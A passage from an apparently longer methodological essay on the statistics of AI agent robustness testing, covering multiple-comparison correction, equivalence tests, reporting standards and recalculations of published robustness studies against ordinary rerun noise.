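The correction has to count every comparison that the tester might have reported as a finding. A single main comparison named in advance needs no correction. Agarwal and Jain named the comparison between the real policies and the sham in advance, so its p-value of 0.061 needs no adjustment. Their comparison with the unassisted agent gave a p-value of 0.032, but it was one of four comparisons on those tasks, and a Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value to 0.13.

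Splitting repeated runs into separate tests adds comparisons without adding evidence. Smytzek and colleagues tested every run with the diagnosis against every run without it, which gave nine comparisons per agent with Qwen3.5 and 55 in total. Their effects were large enough to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but averaging the three runs per issue in each arm and testing once per agent would have used the same data and needed far less correction.

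### Comparing two agents' drops

Suppose agent A loses 6 points under a perturbation and agent B loses 2, each with a standard error of 2 points. Only A's loss is significant, but this doesn't show that A is more fragile. The difference between the losses is 4 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}$, or about 2.8. If the agents were equally fragile, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

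To test the gap between two agents' drops directly, the tester subtracts one agent's drop from the other's on each task, then applies the sign-flip test or the bootstrap to the results. This accounts for tasks on which the perturbation affects both agents. If the agents were tested on different tasks, the bootstrap resamples each agent's tasks separately.

Agarwal and Jain used separate resampling to check whether their policies helped mainly on the tasks they covered. The real policies beat the sham by 25.0 points on the 14 covered tasks and by 6.3 points on 16 uncovered tasks. The difference of 18.8 points had an interval from −4.9 to 42.9 and a p-value of 0.20, so they don't claim that the effect was confined to the covered tasks. The uncovered tasks were also easier, which left less room for improvement.

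The choice of scale can change which agent appears more fragile. If A's success rate falls from 95% to 90% and B's from 60% to 50%, B loses twice as many percentage points. But A's odds of success fall by 53% and B's by only 33%, so A would appear more fragile in a logistic regression, which compares odds. The tester should choose the scale before the test. Percentage points are usually the better choice because they measure the extra failures that users will see.

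### Showing that an agent is robust

A small test may miss a large loss, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that an agent is robust. To support a claim of robustness, the tester needs an *equivalence test*, which starts with a margin, the largest acceptable effect. In the online shop's plan, the margin is 5 percentage points.

The standard procedure runs two one-sided tests, one against a loss of 5 points or more and one against a gain of 5 points or more. Both are significant at the 5% level when the 90% interval for the effect lies entirely between −5 and +5. If only losses matter, a *non-inferiority test* is enough, which requires the lower end of that interval to be above −5.

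Suppose a perturbation has no effect on the agent in the running example. With five runs per arm, the 90% interval extends 3.3 points on either side of the estimate. The non-inferiority test succeeds if the measured loss is below 1.7 points, which happens about 80% of the time. With one run per arm, the interval extends 7.4 points on either side, and the test succeeds only if the perturbed score is at least 2.4 points higher than the clean one.

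The tester must fix the margin before seeing the results, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does. That paper also runs its whole analysis on two samples from the same model, and an agent tester can do the same with two sets of clean runs. If the analysis finds effects between them much more often than 5% of the time, something is wrong with the test or the conditions.

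One result from Smytzek and colleagues supports a claim of this kind. They gave an agent the diagnosis of a different bug from the same project, and it solved 119 of the 300 issues, compared with an average of 118 without a diagnosis. Even if those runs were as noisy as the noisiest pair in the study, the 90% interval for the change in solve rate would be about −3.5 to +4.2 percentage points. For these issues, that is good evidence against a loss of more than 4 points.

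Smytzek and colleagues were rightly more careful about another variant, which left one kind of information out of the diagnosis. On the 147 affected issues, an agent solved 10 to 14 fewer with this variant than with the full diagnosis. The drop was not significant, but they note that the experiment could not detect effects of this size.

Equivalence claims about several perturbations follow a different rule from claims of harm. If the tester calls an agent robust only when it passes all twelve equivalence tests, the thresholds need no correction for multiple testing, because one false pass isn't enough to make the agent qualify. The correction is necessary if the tester instead claims robustness only to the perturbations that passed.

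### Verdicts and reporting

A robustness test should end in one of three verdicts: an effect, no effect larger than a stated margin, or an inconclusive result. The table shows the verdicts for possible results, using a margin of 5 points and considering only losses.

| Estimated effect | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 points | −9.9 to −2.1 | −9.3 to −2.7 | Effect |
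| −1 point | −4.9 to +2.9 | −4.3 to +2.3 | No loss larger than 5 points |
| −3 points | −6.9 to +0.9 | −6.3 to +0.3 | Inconclusive |
| −2 points, from a much larger test | −3.2 to −0.8 | −3.0 to −1.0 | Effect, but no loss larger than 5 points |

The last row shows that a precise test can detect a real effect and also rule out an effect large enough to matter. By these rules, a single pass with 13 losses and 7 gains is inconclusive, and so is Agarwal and Jain's comparison with the sham.

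Readers can check a verdict only if the report includes:

- the number of tasks, the number of runs per task in each arm, and the result of every run
- the clean score, the perturbed score, the difference with its standard error and interval, and the correlation between the arms' task results
- the numbers of lost and gained tasks, with the same counts for clean reruns
- whether the claim covers only the tested tasks or new ones, and which unit the analysis used
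- the margin, the main comparison and the stopping rule, as fixed before the test
- the number of comparisons and the method of correction
- the versions of the model, scaffold, tools, prompts and grader, together with the sampling settings and the dates of the runs
- every missing, repeated or replaced run, and the rule for replacing it

When the runs were collected can affect how much weight a comparison deserves. Rate limits spoiled many of Agarwal and Jain's runs in the second of two rounds, and the researchers replaced them under a rule fixed before the reruns. The unassisted agent kept 25 of its 30 original runs from that round, but all 30 of the real-policy runs were reruns. The comparison between these arms (p = 0.032) therefore mixes the policies' effect with any change in the service between the two periods. The sham runs came almost entirely from the same set of reruns as the real-policy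 runs, so the comparison between those two arms is less exposed to this problem. Readers can see this only because Agarwal and Jain published the origin of every run.

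## Published robustness gaps checked against ordinary variance

Robustness studies differ widely in how well they can separate a perturbation's effect from chance. *AgentPerturb* ran each clean task once. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) ran each task twice in every condition, and *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) repeated single tool calls up to ten times. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated every task three or four times with and without perturbations.

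| Study | Tasks | Runs per task and model | Noise estimate | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentPerturb* | 25 from each of two benchmarks | 1 clean, 12 perturbed (one per perturbation) | None with the main scores | Toolathlon tasks whose runs all finished within budget |
| Gupta | 20 | 8 at each perturbation level, over two agents and two fault levels | None with the main scores | A verified subset |
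| Chen and colleagues | 150 single-turn requests | 10 original, 5 for each of four wordings | Whole score for reruns, single requests for wordings | A list fixed in advance |
| Lyu and colleagues | 620 | 3 clean, 3 for each applicable perturbation | None with the main scores | Problems with checkable solutions |
| Wang and colleagues | A quarter of two agent benchmarks, and 500 search questions | 4 clean, 4 for each type of noise | Standard deviation over runs | Noise tuned to harm a reference agent |

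These studies are examples, so they can't show how often robustness tests use too few runs. Bjarnason and colleagues describe single-run scores as common practice, but they are referring to agent evaluations in general. Measuring how common the problem is in robustness tests would require sampling papers systematically and counting the runs in each arm.

Below, the label "recalculated" marks arithmetic on a study's published numbers that does not appear in the study itself.

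### How far a single clean pass can stray

The perturbed scores in *AgentPerturb* are fairly stable because each averages 300 runs. The clean scores average only 25 runs each and contribute nearly all the noise in the gap. The study ran each episode once, so it can't measure how often a rerun would change a result, but the scores set an upper limit on the noise.

Treating all tasks as equally likely to succeed overstates the noise, so it gives an upper limit. With clean score $C$ and perturbed score $P$, the standard error of the gap on these tasks is at most about

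$$\sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)}{25}+\frac{P(1-P)}{300}}$$

This limit also holds for APEX-Agents, which awards partial credit between 0 and 1, because a score in that range can't vary more than a pass-or-fail score with the same mean. The last two columns of the table are recalculated.

| Model and benchmark | Clean | Perturbed | Gap | Largest possible standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
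| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, APEX-Agents | 88.0 | 47.0 | 41.0 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, APEX-Agents | 64.0 | 36.4 | 27.6 | 10.0 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.1, APEX-Agents | 56.0 | 33.3 | 22.7 | 10.3 | 2.2 |
| GLM-5.2, APEX-Agents | 72.0 | 52.3 | 19.7 | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, APEX-Agents | 81.0 | 68.2 | 12.8 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| Kimi-K3, Toolathlon | 32.0 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, Toolathlon | 32.0 | 28.3 | 3.7 | 9.7 | 0.4 |

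Four of the ten APEX-Agents gaps exceed 1.96 standard errors even under this cautious limit on the noise. After a Bonferroni correction for all 20 model-benchmark combinations, only DeepSeek-V4-Flash's gap remains significant. The real noise is probably smaller than the limit. If the mix of stable and unstable tasks resembles the running example, the standard errors are about a third smaller (recalculated), but still no Toolathlon gap reaches 1.96 standard errors.

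Claude Opus 5 succeeded in eight of 25 clean Toolathlon runs, for a score of 32.0. With seven successes, its clean score would have been 28.0, and it would have appeared to improve slightly under perturbation. Its published relative drop of 11.6%, the smallest on that benchmark, therefore depends on a single run.

GLM-5.2's place at the other end of the ranking is just as fragile. *AgentPerturb* ranks it as the least robust model on Toolathlon, with a relative drop of 55.6%. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max have the same perturbed score, 7.1, but GLM-5.2 solved four clean tasks and Qwen3.8-Max solved three. If GLM-5.2 had failed one more clean task, its relative drop would have been 40.8% (recalculated), the same as Qwen3.8-Max's.

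A small gap is no more reliable than a large one. Kimi-K3 fell only from 40.0 to 39.0 on APEX-Agents, and the study calls it the most robust model on that benchmark. However, the 95% interval for the change could extend to a loss of about 21 points (recalculated), so the result does not establish that the model is robust.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fall of 41 points is far too large to be explained by chance variation in the clean runs. It is also fairly good evidence of a fall on new tasks. Whatever the individual task results were, the two scores limit the paired standard error to about 14 points at most, so the gap is at least 2.9 standard errors (recalculated). Generalizing to new tasks assumes that the 25 tasks resemble a random sample of the work in question. That is doubtful for Toolathlon, because the study reports only 25 of its 79 tasks, chosen by whether the clean run and all twelve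 perturbed runs finished within the compute budget.

GPT-5.6-Sol's published clean Toolathlon score of 34.0 doesn't fit the design. Toolathlon grades each run as a success or a failure, and no number of successes in 25 or fewer runs gives 34.0%. Seventeen successes in 50 runs would, so this model may have had two clean passes.

### When every model falls

All ten models scored lower under perturbation on both benchmarks, which is much better evidence of an effect than any single Toolathlon gap. If the perturbations had no effect, each perturbed score would be lower than the clean score about half the time. Each model had its own clean runs, so luck in one model's clean runs could not affect another model's comparison. All twenty comparisons would then show a drop by chance about once in a million tests (recalculated).

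The average gaps also show that the twelve kinds of perturbation, taken together, lower these models' scores on the tested tasks. The mean fall over the ten models was 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and 6.6 on Toolathlon, or 5.3 and 2.4 standard errors (recalculated) even with the largest possible noise. But all ten models attempted the same 25 tasks from each benchmark, so adding models doesn't strengthen a claim about new tasks.

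Agreement between the models rules out chance as the explanation, but not a cause that affects every model alike, such as slower test machines during the perturbed runs.

Noise in the clean scores also weakens two of the study's broader findings. The ten models' rankings on the two benchmarks are almost independent, and *AgentPerturb* concludes that developers should measure robustness in the environment where they will use the agent. The advice is sensible, but luck in the clean passes could also make the rankings look unrelated. The study also finds only a weak, nonsignificant link between general capability and robustness. Noise in the robustness scores makes any such link look weaker than it is.

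### Counting failures but not recoveries

To find out why perturbed agents fail, *AgentPerturb* examined 30 pairs of runs, 20 from Toolathlon and 10 from APEX-Agents, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the clean task and failed on the perturbed one. In 27 of the 30 pairs, the failing agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it did not suspect in any of them that someone had altered its input.

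The audit attributes all 30 failures to the perturbation. However, it covers only tasks with a successful clean run, so some could be ordinary failures on tasks that the agent solves only sometimes. Counting the pairs that went from a clean failure to a perturbed success would help estimate how many.

For Toolathlon, that number can be calculated from the published scores. A clean score of 28.0 means that the agent solved seven of the 25 tasks. Those seven had 84 perturbed runs, of which 64 succeeded and 20 failed. The perturbed score of 21.4 also corresponds to about 64 successes, but across all 300 perturbed runs. So nearly every perturbed success came from those seven tasks, and about 216 perturbed runs of the other 18 tasks produced almost none (recalculated).

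The 20 losses and no gains are weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be, because they share only seven clean runs. Twenty independent coin tosses would split this unevenly about once in 500,000 tries. Here, each of the seven tasks has 13 runs, one clean and twelve perturbed, and if the perturbations had no effect, any of the 13 could equally well have been the clean one. The probability that all seven clean runs would be successes is then between 3% and 18%, depending on how the 20 failures are spread over the tasks (recalculated). The perturbations may well have caused most of these failures, but a second clean pass over the seven tasks would be much better evidence than the 20 losses.

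The transcripts link 13 of the 30 failures to the edit, because in those runs the agent accepted a corrupted value and used it in its later work. The other 17 include faulty code, invented identifiers and omitted requirements, which are mistakes an agent can also make on a clean task. If the edit didn't cause a failure, the agent's silence about the edit doesn't show that it overlooked the cause.

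The APEX-Agents part of the audit is harder to reconcile with the scores. A fall of 41 points over 300 runs equals the loss of 123 complete successes, and ten pairs can account for at most ten of them (recalculated). Either nearly all of the loss was partial credit, or the audit and the score did not cover the same runs. Chance doesn't explain the 41-point fall, but an error in scoring or run selection remains a possible explanation until this mismatch is resolved.

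### Episodes and tasks

Gupta tested two agent designs on each of 20 tasks in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. ReAct alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion also reflects on its failures. At the strongest perturbation level, the requests contained synonyms, reordered constraints, irrelevant details and corrections made partway through. Half of the runs at every level included tool faults.

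With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% without perturbation to 88.1% at the strongest perturbation level. Each rate covers 160 runs, which Gupta calls episodes, so the agents succeeded in 155 and 141 runs respectively. If all runs are treated as independent, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.005 (recalculated), so the gap on these 20 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

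Conclusions about new tasks require the task as the unit of analysis, and the test result then depends on which tasks lost the 14 successes. Each task had eight runs per level. The table shows recalculated p-values from the sign-flip test for three ways of distributing successes across tasks, each of which would produce the fall from 155 to 141.

| How the 14 lost successes are distributed | Tasks that got worse | p-value |
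|---|---|---|
| One lost on each of 14 tasks | 14 | 0.0001 |
| Two lost on each of 7 tasks | 7 | 0.016 |
| Seven lost on each of 2 tasks | 2 | 0.5 |

If no task improved, at least six must have got worse for the result to be significant. The failures Gupta describes suggest some clustering, since they would tend to recur on the same tasks. In travel tasks, agents left out the payment information needed to confirm a booking, and in support tasks they sometimes closed tickets they should have passed to a human. Publishing the 20 pairs of task results would show whether the result is significant.

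The published differences between the two models imply that GPT-4o, the second model, succeeded in 152 unperturbed runs and 142 strongly perturbed ones, a fall of 6.3 points (recalculated). This replication makes it even less likely that the effect on these 20 tasks is due to chance. But GPT-4o may have lost its successes on the same few tasks as the first model, so its result can't replace a larger task set.

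The study's claim that the two models are about equally reliable has better support. GPT-4o had three fewer successes than Gemini over 480 runs each. If the runs are independent, the recalculated 90% interval for the difference is roughly −4 to +2 percentage points, which is reasonable evidence against a large difference on these tasks. GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini.

### Gaps of one or two runs

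Studies often draw their most practical advice from comparisons within small subgroups, where a few runs can decide the result. In a separate experiment, Gupta tested each type of tool fault on its own, with 80 runs per type. Agents succeeded in 93.75% of runs when tools refused calls because of rate limits and in 96.25% with a mixture of faults. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm and suggests that agents struggle to wait and try again.

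The difference is 75 successes against 77. If the two conditions were equally difficult, chance would produce a gap at least that large about seven times in ten (recalculated). Even the widest gap in the experiment, 75 for rate limits against 79 for timeouts, has a p-value of about 0.2. The mixed condition is also the wrong baseline for measuring harm, because it contains faults too. A fault-free arm would show how much each type of fault reduces the number of successes.

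The preference for simpler agents rests on similarly few runs. ReAct fell from 78 to 72 successes out of 80 and Reflexion from 77 to 69, so Reflexion lost only two more runs (recalculated). ReAct recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it encountered and Reflexion from 35 of 52. That difference has a p-value of about 0.13 if every fault is treated as independent, but faults within the same run are unlikely to be.

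*AgentPerturb* similarly compares edits to the descriptions of an agent's tools. For the model Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21.1 points, compared with 4.3 for adding a fake tool and 5.3 for removing a real one. The paper reports that the subtlest edit does the most damage because a false description produces no error message to warn the agent.

The explanation is plausible, but the counts are small. The three drops correspond to net losses of four runs in 19, one in 23 and one in 19 (recalculated). If five failures were divided at random between two groups of 19, the split would be four to one or more uneven about one time in three. *AgentPerturb* cautions that these comparisons are descriptive, because the groups differ in size and contain different tasks. The result is a good reason to run a larger test of misleading tool descriptions.

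### Deviations in different units

Researchers who measure rerun noise can still reach the wrong conclusion if they express the noise and the effect in different units. Chen and colleagues tested three models on 150 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models make the right function calls with the right arguments. They ran the original requests ten times at temperature 0. They then made four harmless changes, such as collapsing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools, and ran each changed version five times.

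The paper's main finding is that variation between wordings is 11 to 58 times as large as variation between reruns. The paper concludes that evaluators should spend their budget on different wordings instead of more reruns.

This ratio compares the standard deviations of two kinds of difference. For reruns, Chen and colleagues subtract one score over 150 requests from another. For wordings, they subtract a single request's result under one wording from its result under another, which gives −1, 0 or +1, and take the standard deviation of those values.

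If requests vary independently, the standard deviation of differences between whole scores is $\sqrt{150}$, or about 12, times smaller than that of differences on single requests. The published ratio would therefore be about 12 even if changing the wording had no effect, and for the larger Llama model it was 11.

The appendix contains the rerun figures for single requests. Ten reruns form 45 pairs, and 150 requests give 6,750 differences for each model. For the two Llama models, Chen and colleagues divide these differences according to whether both runs reported the same server fingerprint, a code that identifies the provider's system configuration. For the smaller model, the standard deviation was 5.1 percentage points over 1,887 differences with matching fingerprints and 2.9 points over the other 4,863. The combined figure is

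$$\sqrt{\frac{1887\times 5.1^2+4863\times 2.9^2}{6750}}\approx 3.7 \text{ points}$$

The median standard deviation between wordings was 16.3 points for the same model. Dividing it by the unrounded rerun figure gives 4.5. The table shows the same calculation for all three models, with recalculated figures in the third and fourth columns.

| Model | Between wordings, single requests | Between reruns, single requests | Ratio in the same unit | Published ratio |
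|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 points | 3.7 points | 4.5 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 points | 10.1 points | 1.0 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.5 points | 11 points | 1.7 | 16 |

Rerun noise explains all the variation between wordings for the larger Llama model. For the other two models, the wording seems to matter, though much less than the published ratios suggest. According to an appendix note, the two kinds of rerun figure, which are at different levels, are not directly comparable, but the main comparison mixes the same two levels.

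Squaring these deviations gives the share of requests whose outcomes differ, because the average scores are almost equal. For Gemini, about 3.4% of outcomes differ between wordings and 1.2% between reruns, so rewording adds about two changed outcomes per hundred requests. For the smaller Llama model, it adds about 2.5 per hundred (recalculated). These estimates use reruns of the original wording as the noise floor and would change if the reworded requests were noisier.

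The ratio of 4.5 for the smaller Llama model is also imprecise. Only one of its 150 requests changed outcome between reruns, and the published standard deviation implies that it did so in one run of ten (recalculated). The ratio's denominator therefore depends on a single unusual answer among 1,500.

Wording had little effect on overall scores. The best and worst wordings scored about 2 points apart for Gemini, 1.9 for the smaller Llama model and 0.1 for the larger one. Changing the wording mainly affected which requests succeeded.

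The advice to skip reruns shouldn't be applied to agents. Each test here involved a single turn, and Chen and colleagues warn against generalizing to longer tasks. In the coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, a typical score over 500 tasks had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 47 points for the difference between two runs of a single task (recalculated), compared with 4 to 11 points in the function-calling test.

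### Large gaps with repeated runs in both arms

Wang and colleagues added noise to either the user's messages or the results that tools returned. User noise included vague or contradictory instructions, and tool noise included failed calls, missing data and misleading content. A language model generated the noise under instructions to keep each task solvable. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, Qwen3-Max with reasoning enabled scored 87% without noise and 56% with tool noise. The standard deviations over four runs were 2 and 3 points, respectively.

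The 31-point gap is about 17 standard errors (recalculated). Every other model on τ²-bench also lost at least 13 points to tool noise, and each loss is at least 8 standard errors.

The published standard deviations need some caution. Many of those for search are 3 or 4 points, but the standard deviation of a score can't exceed 2.2 points if the 500 questions change outcome independently. Something may have affected many questions in the same run, or the study may have calculated the deviations differently. The main result doesn't depend on these deviations. Even if the τ²-bench sample had only 25 tasks, four runs per arm would limit the standard error for Qwen3-Max to about 6 points (recalculated), so a fall of 31 points would still be significant.

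User noise had smaller effects, and the repeated runs help show which are reliable. Qwen3-Max fell from 87% to 78%, a drop of about 4 standard errors. The model o3 fell from 70% to 68%, a drop of only 1.4 standard errors, so the result is inconclusive.

Wang and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the noise generator's instructions to do as much harm as possible to a strong reference agent, then used the final instructions for every model. The gaps therefore measure the effect of noise selected to be harmful, and ordinary tool errors might do less damage. They also define a strict success criterion that rejects a correct result if noise caused the agent to stray along the way. Applying it would lower noisy scores more than clean ones, so a fair comparison has to grade both noisy and clean runs on the final outcome alone.

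Lyu and colleagues found even larger falls on science problems. They split each of 620 problems into 3 to 13 connected turns and introduced errors or changes at one point. Eight models made three new runs in each condition. Reasoning errors, such as suggesting an unsuitable method, lowered the success rate by an average of 50.7 points, with a range of 43.3 to 59.5 points across the models.

Not every perturbation suits every problem, so some comparisons used fewer than 620 tasks. With 100 tasks, the standard error of one model's gap would be at most about 4 points if the claim covers only those tasks and 9 points if it extends to new ones (recalculated). An average fall of 50 points is much larger than either.

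The experiment also includes something close to a sham edit, which replaced scientific terms with equivalents, such as "ascorbic acid" with "vitamin C". This edit lowered the success rate by about 3.4 points when made early in a problem and 9.6 points when made late. A misleading suggestion about the method lowered it by about 30.6 points early and 37.3 points late, which is 27 to 28 points more than the synonym edit at each stage (recalculated). The two edits differed in length, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

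One misleading suggestion lowered the average success rate by 44.8 points, and three lowered it by 72.5. A real effect should grow with repetition in this way.

These gaps are reliable, but some perturbations require the agent to do more than solve the original problem. In one example, the agent correctly calculated that an error in a cone's height contributes $\frac{10}{3}\pi$ cm³ to the error in its volume. In the perturbed version, the user then says that a worksheet records $\frac{20}{3}\pi$ and tells the agent to use that value. An agent that does so fails the task, so the measured drop reflects both poor error checking and obedience to the user. Another perturbation removes a condition that the solution needs, such as the temperature of a reaction, and may leave the task unsolvable.

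The grading rule could also enlarge the gaps. Lyu and colleagues counted a criterion as satisfied only if a language model and human graders both judged it satisfied, so every disagreement counted as a failure. If perturbed transcripts are harder to judge, they will produce more disagreements, and therefore lower scores, even when the agent's work is equally good. More runs would not remove this bias, but the rate of disagreement in each arm would show how large it could be.
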